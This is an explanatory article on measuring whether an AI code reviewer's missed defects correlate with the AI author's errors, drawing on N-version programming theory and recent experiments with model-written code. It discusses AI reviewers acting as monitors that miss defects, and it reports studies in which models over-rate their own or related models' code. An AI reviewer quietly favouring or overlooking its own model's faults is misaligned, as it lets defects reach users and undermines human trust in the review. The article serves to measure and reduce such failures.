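# Measuring whether an AI code reviewer's errors are independent of an AI code author's

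## What a code review catches and what it lets through

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a change to a program before it goes into the main copy of the code. Teams use it to find faults early, keep code readable and spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. For most of its history, both author and reviewer were people. Since 2025, a large language model has often written the change, and increasingly a second model, or a second copy of the same one, reviews it. Such a review protects the software only to the extent that the reviewer catches the faults this particular author makes. If author and reviewer tend to make mistakes in the same places, a clean review gives less assurance than the reviewer's general record would suggest, and the difference can be measured.

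### How a change reaches the reviewer, and what comes back

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code to carry out a task. When it finishes, it submits its edits as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the project's main branch. The pull request shows the edits as a "diff", a line-by-line listing of additions and deletions. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. A reviewer examines the change, leaves comments, and either accepts it or sends it back. The developer then revises it, automated tests typically run again, and the cycle repeats until the change is merged. The developer and the reviewer can each be a person or an AI.

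On GitHub, users can choose Copilot, the company's AI assistant, from the same menu that lists human reviewers, and its comments usually arrive in under 30 seconds, according to GitHub's documentation. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a product in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step then checks their candidate findings against the code's behavior to remove false alarms. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Because the same underlying model will have different error rates in different setups, "reviewer model" and "author model" should each refer to a model together with its tools and prompts. Both products also read instruction files stored in the project. The author model may have read some of the same files, so the pair can start from the same written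 assumptions.

Most reviewers return comments. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compares models as reviewers, each finding consists of a file, a range of lines, a type, a severity, a description and sometimes suggested code. Other reviewers return a verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a written requirement and a function and asked for a yes or a no, in some versions with an explanation and a fix. A reviewer can also return a corrected program. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the reviewer reads the problem and the author's draft, then writes the final program. It may not run any code, which makes the review "static". The results show whether the program worked before and after the review but not what the reviewer noticed, so Xiang and colleagues count fixes, where a failing draft becomes a passing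 one, and regressions, where the reviewer breaks a draft that worked.

Turning a reviewer's comments into a verdict requires a rule. Anthropic's reviewer does not approve or block changes, but a team can write a check that blocks a merge while any finding is labeled "Important". That check would let through a real defect that the reviewer noticed but labeled a "nit".

### Why one model checks another

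Teams usually use AI code reviewers because of the volume of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), which describes the reviewer OpenAI built for its Codex coding agent, starts from the observation that agents produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that began with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months without writing a line by hand. Their agent reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, responds to the feedback and repeats until every agent reviewer is satisfied. People may review the change but don't have to. At Anthropic, Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

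It is also not clear that people review AI-written code well. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that model-written code looks plausible even when it is faulty, and that people tend to trust automated systems and check them less. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether, but concedes that a model may silently approve code where an unsure person would speak up, and that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may miss the same kinds of errors.

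*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) counts pull requests instead of survey responses, and its figure is lower. It identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some changes reviewed by both. Two different products may still run on the same model.

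Most recently, some AI reviewers have gained the authority to approve changes as well as comment on them. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, available since September 2026 and off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number a change needs before merging. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a similar step at PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, where an AI reviewer can now approve changes from the project's own maintainers. When a model only comments, a person may still have to review the change and could catch a defect the model missed, but that review is no longer required once the model's approval is enough to merge.

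### The error rates

A defect is a fault that makes the code behave differently from what the task required. Problems with naming or layout don't count. An escaped defect is one that is still in the code after review.

To count either, someone has to know which code is faulty. A common way to find out is to use a hidden test suite, a set of checks that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Neither the author nor the reviewer sees these checks. Code that fails a check is defective, and code that passes them all counts as correct, though it may have faults the checks don't cover. Researchers often put the code and its tests into a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule. Every reviewer gets the same tasks and is scored by the same rule, so their scores are comparable.

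In an invented example, an author model submits 280 changes, of which 200 are sound and 80 are faulty. Sixty of the faulty changes contain one defect and 20 contain two, for a total of 100 defects. The reviewer rejects every change in which it reports a problem. Of its 80 reports, 60 identify a real defect and 20 are false alarms, each on a different sound change.

| What one counts | Total | Reviewer flags | Reviewer lets through | Error rate |
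|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 100 | 60 | 40 | miss rate 40% |
| Faulty changes | 80 | 53 | 27 | false approval rate 34% |
| Sound changes | 200 | 20 | 180 | false rejection rate 10% |

Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports, here 60 of 100. The miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are right, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The false approval rate is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound changes that it rejects.

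Papers use these labels inconsistently. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive outcome, so a "false negative" in their paper is sound code that the model rejected. In work on defect detection, a false negative is a missed defect, which is nearly the opposite. It is therefore safer to compare papers by the event each label refers to than by the label itself.

Recall and precision usually pull against each other. A reviewer that comments on everything suspicious will find more defects and raise more false alarms, and developers stop reading a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues say openly that they gave up some recall for this reason. They want to post findings that maximize

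$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where the first cost is the damage that a correct finding prevents, the second is a person's time to check the finding, and the third is the harm done by a false alarm. This is a reasonable way to run a product that people will actually use. But it means that the reviewer may stay silent about a defect it half suspects, and in the counts above that silence is a miss.

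The most readily available figures about a reviewer often describe the comments it made rather than the defects it missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments and that over 80% of reactions to comments are positive. Both figures are based on comments, so a defect the reviewer never commented on cannot lower either of them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows how many defects a reviewer can miss even when most of its comments are useful. It tested nine reviewing systems on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third.

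### A missed defect and a wrong approval

In the table, the reviewer misses 40% of defects but approves only 34% of faulty changes. The rates differ because twenty of the changes have two defects, and the reviewer needs to find only one defect to stop a change.

Of the sixty changes with one defect, the reviewer finds the defect in 36 and wrongly approves the other 24. Suppose that in the twenty changes with two defects, it finds both in seven, one in ten, and neither in three. It has again found 60% of the defects (24 of 40), but it wrongly approves only the three changes where it found neither, which brings the total to 27 wrong approvals.

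If a reviewer misses each defect with probability *m*, independently of the other defects in the change, it approves a change containing *k* defects with probability *m* to the power *k*. With a miss rate of 40% and two defects per change, the false approval rate is 16%. But if the reviewer always found both defects or neither, perhaps because it sometimes misunderstood a whole change, the false approval rate would be 40%, even though recall would still be 60%. Calculating either rate from the other therefore requires knowing how missed defects cluster within changes.

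The per-change figure can also overstate how well a reviewer performs. In ten of the changes it stopped, the reviewer reported one defect and missed the other. The author then repairs the reported defect and resubmits the change. If the reviewer misses the second defect again, which is quite likely because the same reviewer is reading much the same code, the defect merges. All ten changes still count as successes in the per-change figure. The effect grows with the size of the change. With five defects in each change, and under the same condition as above, this reviewer would stop 99% of faulty changes while failing to report two in every five defects. Rejecting a faulty change over an imaginary problem also counts as a catch.

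Which rate to use depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person then examines the whole change, or the author discards it and starts again, the false approval rate is close to what the team needs. The miss rate is the better measure in a loop like the one Lopopolo describes, where the agent patches whatever its reviewers mention and asks for another review, because the defects they never mention reach users.

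### Whose defects?

Suppose an author model's work contains 100 defects and its reviewer has a recall of 60%. If the author fixes everything the reviewer reports and nothing else catches the rest, 40 defects escape. This estimate depends on the 60% having been measured on defects like these. If the vendor measured it on mistakes made by human programmers, and the reviewer finds only 45% of this author's mistakes, then 55 escape, over a third more than the team expected. The team needed the conditional miss rate, which is the miss rate measured only on defects made by one named author model.

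There is some reason to expect an AI reviewer to catch fewer of the problems in code written by its own underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on known problems in OpenAI's own code and found that it recovered a consistently larger share of those in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex, the same underlying model as the reviewer. They suggest that the difference may arise because the two kinds of code are not equally hard to verify, and the comparison doesn't rule that out. The test also included only problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it left out any defects the earlier reviewer missed. Recall on all the defects in the code could well be lower, for both kinds of code.

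The benchmark figures are also limited because human developers made the 174 defects that Pereira and colleagues used, which come from the history of 11 open-source Python projects. An agent's defects might be easier or harder to spot, so the "about a third" figure may not apply to a team whose code comes from an agent.

Public records cannot settle the matter either. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb have data on a quarter of a million AI-reviewed changes, but they say they cannot assess whether authors and reviewers fail together, because the records don't identify which model was used or which defects were present. They propose a controlled experiment in which researchers plant the defects (seeded defects) and the reviewer is the same model as the author, a related model or an independent one.

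For any given AI author and reviewer, we need to know what share of the author's defects the reviewer misses and how far that share is from the reviewer's advertised miss rate. A gap alone would not show that the two models' errors are linked, since some authors may make defects that every reviewer finds hard to catch.

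## What it means for the two models' errors to be independent

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. This definition works for two coin tosses, or for two programs that receive the same input, but it doesn't directly fit an author and a reviewer, because a reviewer can miss a defect only where the author has made one. When the code has no defects, the probability of a miss is undefined, so it can't be compared with the probability of a miss when the code has one. Testing whether an AI reviewer's errors are independent of an AI author's therefore requires a different comparison, and the choice of comparison affects the answer.

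### Three definitions

Independence can be defined as *equal miss rates*, meaning that the reviewer misses the same share of this author's defects as of other authors' defects. If this holds, a team can rely on a vendor's published miss rate. Whether it holds depends partly on which other authors are included in the comparison.

A gap in miss rates may only mean that this author's defects are hard for any reviewer to find. *Independence at equal difficulty* accounts for this by requiring that, among defects that are equally hard to find, the reviewer misses this author's as often as anyone else's. Suppose a requirement is unclear and the author misreads it. A reviewer running on the same model may misread it in the same way and conclude that the code is right. The same reviewer might have objected if another author had misread the requirement differently. This author and reviewer would then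 not be independent, even at equal difficulty.

Researchers can also measure independence without a review. They give both models the same task, have each write its own program, and count the tests that both programs fail. The models show *independence of separate attempts* if both fail the same test no more often than expected by chance, given their individual failure rates. This is the easiest property to measure because it requires only tasks and tests, and researchers have studied it since the 1980s.

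Any of these properties can hold while another fails. The theory that explains this comes from safety-critical software, where engineers wanted one program to back up another.

### Why independent work produces dependent failures

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version on each input, usually taking the majority's answer. Code review is most like a system with only two versions, where either one is enough to prevent a failure. In a nuclear plant, for example, either of two separate channels may be able to trigger a shutdown, so the protection fails only if both channels fail on the same event. Similarly, a defect escapes review only if the author makes it and the reviewer misses it.

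Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often two versions fail together when the teams have no contact at all. They treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that a population of programmers would write. The function θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on input x, and later writers call it the difficulty of x. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x) squared. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

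$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. The other term is a variance, which is never negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as the product of their failure rates. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes the second condition more likely, which raises the probability that the other coin also lands tails.

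The effect is small for the coins because the two conditions are so similar. It can be very large when failures are rare and fall on a few hard inputs, which is a better description of most software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an invented program with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplication suggests that two versions will fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Once one version has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing on the same input. In general, this conditional probability is

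$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}$$

So far both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work by different methods, for instance in different programming languages. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

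$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy under the other, and then the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. This can't happen in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where independence is the best possible result.

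Littlewood and colleagues doubted that engineers could put numbers into these formulas for a new project, because estimating the difficulty of even one input would take many separately written programs. Paying human teams to write them was prohibitively expensive. With an AI author, researchers can estimate a task's difficulty by running it a hundred times and counting the failures.

### From two programs to an author and a reviewer

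The theory is about two programs that do the same job, so applying it to review is an adaptation. Let x be a point in the work where the author could go wrong, such as a requirement to implement or a boundary case to handle. Let a(x) be the chance that the author errs at x, and m(x) the chance that the reviewer misses that error. The probability that a defect escapes at a randomly chosen point is then

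$$P(\text{escape}) = E[a\,m] = E[a]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(a, m)$$

Dividing by E[a], the author's overall error rate, gives the conditional miss rate:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{defect}) = E[m] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, m)}{E[a]}$$

This avoids the original difficulty because m(x) is the chance of missing an error at x *if the author makes one*. It is defined even at points where the author almost never errs, although measuring it there may require planting an error. E[m] is the miss rate on defects spread evenly over all points.

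Consider an author whose work consists of two equally common kinds of code, routine and hard, with 500 points of each.

| | Routine code | Hard code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the author errs | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Defects | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that the reviewer misses an error | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Escaped defects | 2 | 30 | 32 |

Thirty-two of the 60 defects escape, but a team that knew only the two averages would expect 24. The conditional miss rate is therefore 53% instead of 40%. The covariance is 0.032 − 0.024 = 0.008, and dividing it by 0.06 gives the extra 13 percentage points.

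None of this requires a special link between the models, because the reviewer misses 60% of defects in hard code whoever made them. The pair satisfies independence at equal difficulty and still has a miss rate well above the average. Suppose the reviewer also shares some of this author's misunderstandings, and misses 80% of this author's defects in hard code but only 60% of other authors'. Then 42 defects escape, and the conditional miss rate is 70%. Any reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses would produce the increase from 40% to 53%, but the further increase to 70% is specific to this pair, and a team might avoid it by choosing a different reviewer of the same general quality.

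The covariance can also reduce the number of missed defects. An author with the opposite weaknesses, one that errs at 10% of the routine points and 2% of the hard ones, would still make 60 defects, but the original reviewer would miss only 16 of them, or 27%.

The published miss rate is unlikely to be E[m], because whoever introduced a benchmark's defects had weak spots of their own. If human programmers erred at 3% of routine points and 5% of hard ones, this reviewer would miss 45% of their defects, and the team would see a gap of 8 points, not 13. The miss rates can therefore be equal even when the covariance isn't zero. In this example, equal rates require only that the AI author and the human programmers divide their defects between routine and hard code in the same proportions.

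Whether the two models' errors appear independent also depends on how finely one divides the work. Within "hard code", this author's defects might be mostly timing errors and other authors' mostly wrong formulas. If timing errors are harder for the reviewer to spot, it will miss more of this author's defects. The pair will then seem to have a special link, when the real cause is a difference in difficulty hidden by using only two broad categories. Finer categories would help separate these explanations, but each category needs enough defects for a reliable miss rate.

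Tests and earlier reviews also change the mix of easy and hard defects. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the difficulty model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines a trade-off in which each version becomes more reliable but the versions may become less diverse. Review has a similar effect. Of the 32 defects that escape in the table, 30 are in hard code. If the same reviewer reads the repaired change again, with the same chance of missing each defect and no memory of the first reading, it will miss 57.5% of those that remain. Its conditional miss rate rises because the first review removed most of the easy defects.

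An independent reviewer can still be a bad one. If a reviewer misses 90% of defects in every kind of code, its misses have no covariance with any author's errors. But it would let through 54 of these 60 defects, far more than the reviewer whose misses are concentrated where this author errs most.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), came shortly after Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program without discussing it among themselves. The program takes simulated radar readings and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more, and counted a test as failed if any of the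 version's 241 outputs differed from that of a carefully checked reference program. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests.

Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same test if their failures were independent. Their figures imply about 126 such tests in the million. They observed 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

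Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form, but forgot that the angle can be either zero or 180 degrees. This oversight made one version fail 37 tests, and another version with the same fault failed all 37 of those tests too.

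The calculation assumes that a version is equally likely to fail on every test. A rejection of independence could therefore mean that some tests are harder than others, that the programmers' errors were more closely linked, or both. Given Eckhardt and Lee's result, we would expect a rejection even if the teams had worked in complete isolation. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one application they studied.

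Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the Knight and Leveson experiment, arguing that the programming process had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that the critics had counted identical faults, when the question was how often versions failed on the same input. Different faults, sometimes in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, involving one of the critics, that also rejected independence.

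The critics had a point about process, though. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk showed that better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development protocol can greatly reduce the number of coincident failures. In the original data, dependence reduced the benefit of having several versions but left much of it. Littlewood and colleagues note that majority votes among three of the 27 versions were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

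### The same tests on AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI instead of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running a total of 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

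Most of the faulty programs made the same kind of mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. The error appeared across agents and languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed exactly the same tests. A reviewer with the same misconception about circles would presumably approve the code.

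A single specification can't show how common such overlaps are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures under independence is

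$$E_{12} = \frac{F_1 F_2}{T}$$

For example, if one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, independent failures would overlap on 1.2 tests on average. An overlap of three is about 2.4 standard deviations above that average. Because the formula uses each program's own number of failures, two poor programs don't count as dependent merely because both fail often.

On ordinary inputs, the overlap in errors between two programs averaged 2.04 standard deviations above expectation, and the excess was statistically significant for 65.9% of pairs. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. Errors overlapped more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

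Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much the overlap reduces the reliability gained by voting. They had groups of three or five programs vote, and compared the gain in reliability with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the possible gain and groups of five 0.44. When every program in the group came from one model, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Even the most reliable pairing of two models was no more reliable than the best model on its own.

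Like Knight and Leveson, Nogueira and colleagues treat all tests as equally hard in their baseline, a limitation they acknowledge. Analyzing edge cases separately helps, but difficulty still varies within each group. Their results therefore rule out independence of separate attempts but are much weaker evidence about independence at equal difficulty. The difference between same-model and different-model groups is more informative because both faced the same problems, and it suggests that part of the difficulty is specific to the model. The study did not include the largest models, and the errors of the stronger models it did include overlapped less with those of the others, so the overlap between today's leading models could be smaller.

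Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail, the arrangement that most resembles review. They compared programs from 14 models with programs that people had submitted to an online contest site before AI coding tools were common. They measured the gain from pairing as the average failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs. If single programs fail once in 10,000 tests, independent failures would make pairs 10,000 times as reliable. On one problem, at that failure rate, pairs of human programs were 168 times as reliable as single programs, pairs of AI programs about 3,300 times, and pairs of one human and one AI program about 6,300 times. On another problem, with single programs failing once in 100,000 tests, independence would have made pairs 100,000 times as reliable, but the figures were 212, 119 and 407, respectively.

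Pairs of AI programs did worse than independence would predict on all three problems in the study. Some human–AI pairs did better, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for. Different inputs were hard for people and for models. On three-quarters of the tests for one problem, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time.

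A large ratio can be misleading, however. Almeida and colleagues found a more than 2.9-million-fold improvement when they paired human programs with programs from openly downloadable models, but they call this figure deceptive. The AI programs failed often, but on different tests from the human programs, and the human program supplied nearly all of the pair's reliability.

### From shared failures to missed defects

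These experiments measure how often two *authors* fail together. Let b(x) be the chance that the reviewer model would err at x if it were writing the code itself. The experiments provide evidence about the covariance of a and b, but in the review formula, the number of escaped defects depends on the covariance of a and m.

Writing and checking are different tasks, so b and m can differ in either direction. A model may notice that someone else's draft crashes on an empty list even if it couldn't devise a correct algorithm itself. It may also accept a plausible wrong program for a task it could solve. Suppose an author fails 100 tasks, and the reviewer model, working alone, fails 50 of the same ones. Its conditional miss rate would be 50% if it missed the faults in exactly the tasks it couldn't do itself, but these counts are consistent with any rate from zero to 100%. Statistics such as phi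 and kappa, which express the overlap between two models as a single number, have the same limitation when they are calculated from separate attempts.

Two models can also fail the same test because of different mistakes. If they misunderstand a requirement in different ways, both of their programs may fail, but each model would probably object to the other's code. Counting shared failures then understates how well the pair would do in review. Conversely, the same mistake can produce different test failures. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found one problem where 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of a single error in reasoning. A reviewer that reasoned in the same way might miss the fault in all of them, even though their test results look fairly diverse.

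There is still reason to expect that code that is hard to write correctly is also hard to check. Knight and Leveson suggested that common faults may come from typical misconceptions and be hard to detect with ordinary verification, whereas compilers and tests tend to catch more random faults. In their reply to critics, they argued that people who design tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs, and cited a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. If the same is true of AI reviewers, a(x) and m(x) will tend to rise together, especially when the same model writes and reviews the code. Testing this requires giving reviewers defects that particular author models actually made and counting how many the reviewers miss.

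## Miss rates for each pairing of author and reviewer

When reviewer model *j* inspects code by author model *i*, the conditional miss rate of the pair is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{defects by author } i \text{ that reviewer } j \text{ does not report}}{\text{all defects by author } i \text{ in the test set}}$$

and its recall is $R_{ij} = 1 - M_{ij}$. Because reviews vary from run to run, it helps to repeat each one and average the results. Arranging the rates in a grid, with a row for each author and a column for each reviewer, gives the author-by-reviewer table. The cells on its diagonal are the ones where a model reviews its own code.

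How each author and reviewer is set up can greatly affect the miss rates. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework. Strengthened tests showed that 55 were wrong. The model accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. For 32 of the 55, however, the task may not have required the behavior that the failing test checks, and without those patches neither of the study's hypotheses about accuracy holds. If one reviewer in the table ran at low effort and another at high effort, the difference between their miss rates would reflect the settings as much as the models.

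### What a single row or column can hide

Here is an invented table of miss rates for two models, P and Q.

| | Reviewer P | Reviewer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Author P | 50% | 40% |
| Author Q | 30% | 20% |

The miss rate is 20 percentage points higher for P's defects than for Q's, whoever reviews them, and 10 points higher when P reviews than when Q does, whoever wrote the code. These two differences account for every cell in the table, so P has no particular blind spot for its own mistakes. Someone who tested only reviewer P might conclude that it does, because it misses half of its own defects but 30% of Q's. Someone who tested only P's code would probably conclude the same, because Q finds more of P's defects than P does.

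The number of defects an author introduces doesn't determine how hard they are to find. A careless author can have a low miss rate if most of its defects are slips that any reviewer would notice, and a careful author can have a high one if its few remaining defects are all subtle.

Studies with one author and several reviewers are fairly common, probably because the same set of defects can be used to test every reviewer. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used 110 faulty Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the tests Haiku could see but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6-terra, from a different company, blocked 33 of them in at least one of eight readings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as Haiku, blocked four. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that models overlook faults in code written by their own company's models.

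But a function counted as blocked only if the reviewer graded some finding a "blocker". When Dong counted findings of any grade, the order reversed, with Sonnet flagging 59.1% of the faulty functions and GPT-5.6-terra 34.5%. The order also reversed for correct functions. Sonnet flagged fewer of them than GPT-5.6-terra under the strict rule (3.3% against 16.0%) and more under the loose one (34.0% against 19.3%). Sonnet seems to comment freely but rarely call anything serious, and without code from a second author we can't tell whether it does this only with Claude's code. The two reviewers also ran with different sampling settings. Sonnet gave nearly the same verdict each time, so its eight readings had less chance to catch faults that a single reading missed. Dong therefore treats the result as a difference between two setups, not as evidence of favoritism.

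*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also used a single author model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts contained 150 planted errors. Given only the material to review, GPT-5.4 found 39.8% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.3%, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 27.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.9%. Whether a different model beats the author's own therefore depends on which model is chosen, and also on the metric. On the ten programs, GPT-5.4, which could also see the original request in this comparison, had higher recall than Claude Opus 4.6 (40.0% against 36.7%) but lower precision (35.6% against 46.9%) and a lower F1, which combines the two. Song says that the design can't separate a reviewer's independence from its skill, and recommends varying both author and reviewer.

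A single column, with one reviewer and several authors, has the opposite problem. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that CodeRabbit's reviewer suggested refactoring more often on Claude Code's pull requests than on Copilot's (35.0% against 10.5%), but they point out that the difference may come from the pull requests themselves. Trębacz and colleagues' comparison of Codex-written and human-written code is also a single column.

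Such a comparison can mislead badly when the authors' answers differ in quality. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, models from four families chose the better of two answers to general prompts, in every combination of judge and author. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16.0 percentage points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, and across the four families this measure of favoritism had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each favored their own by 7.6 points.

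### The same-model gap

With two models in both roles, the separate effects can be removed by simple arithmetic. Write each recall as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the author, an effect of the reviewer, and whatever is left over for that particular pair:

$$R_{ij} = \mu + a_i + r_j + s_{ij}$$

The same-model gap is the average recall of the two cross-model pairs minus the average recall of the two same-model pairs:

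$$G = \frac{R_{12} + R_{21}}{2} - \frac{R_{11} + R_{22}}{2}$$

Each author and each reviewer appears once in both averages, so the subtraction removes μ and all the *a* and *r* terms and leaves

$$G = \frac{s_{12} + s_{21} - s_{11} - s_{22}}{2}$$

In the invented table, both averages are 65%, so the gap is zero. If each model missed another 10% of its own defects, the cross-model average would stay at 65% but the same-model average would fall to 55%, making the gap 10 points.

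The eight-model experiment in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), by Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, allows the same calculation on older models. Each model wrote Java functions and judged all the models' functions, including its own. Crupi and colleagues measured over-rating as the share of functions a judge approved minus the share that passed the tests. GPT-4-turbo over-rated its own code by 41 points and the other models' code by an average of 26, which suggests a strong bias, but the bias looks much smaller in a two-by-two table with GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 over-rated GPT-3.5's code by 35 points, and GPT-3.5 over-rated both models' code by 13. The same-model average is therefore 27 and the cross-model average 24, a gap of 3 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the largest DeepSeek Coder or CodeLlama model in the study gives a gap of 6.5 or 7.5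 points. The gap is perhaps smaller with GPT-3.5 because the two GPT models resemble each other. These figures measure general leniency rather than missed defects, but the gap depends on which model is paired with GPT-4.

The gap is also a single number for both models, so it can't show whether P is unusually bad at reviewing its own code or Q is unusually good at reviewing P's. Either would change the gap in the same way. At least three models are needed to estimate a separate figure for each. In a larger table, the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal averages still removes the separate effects of author and reviewer, provided that every model appears in both roles and no cell is empty. If some cells are empty, a regression can help, such as the one in *Play Favorites* (2025), which predicts a judge's score from a separate measure of the work's quality, plus a term that applies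 only when the judge wrote the work.

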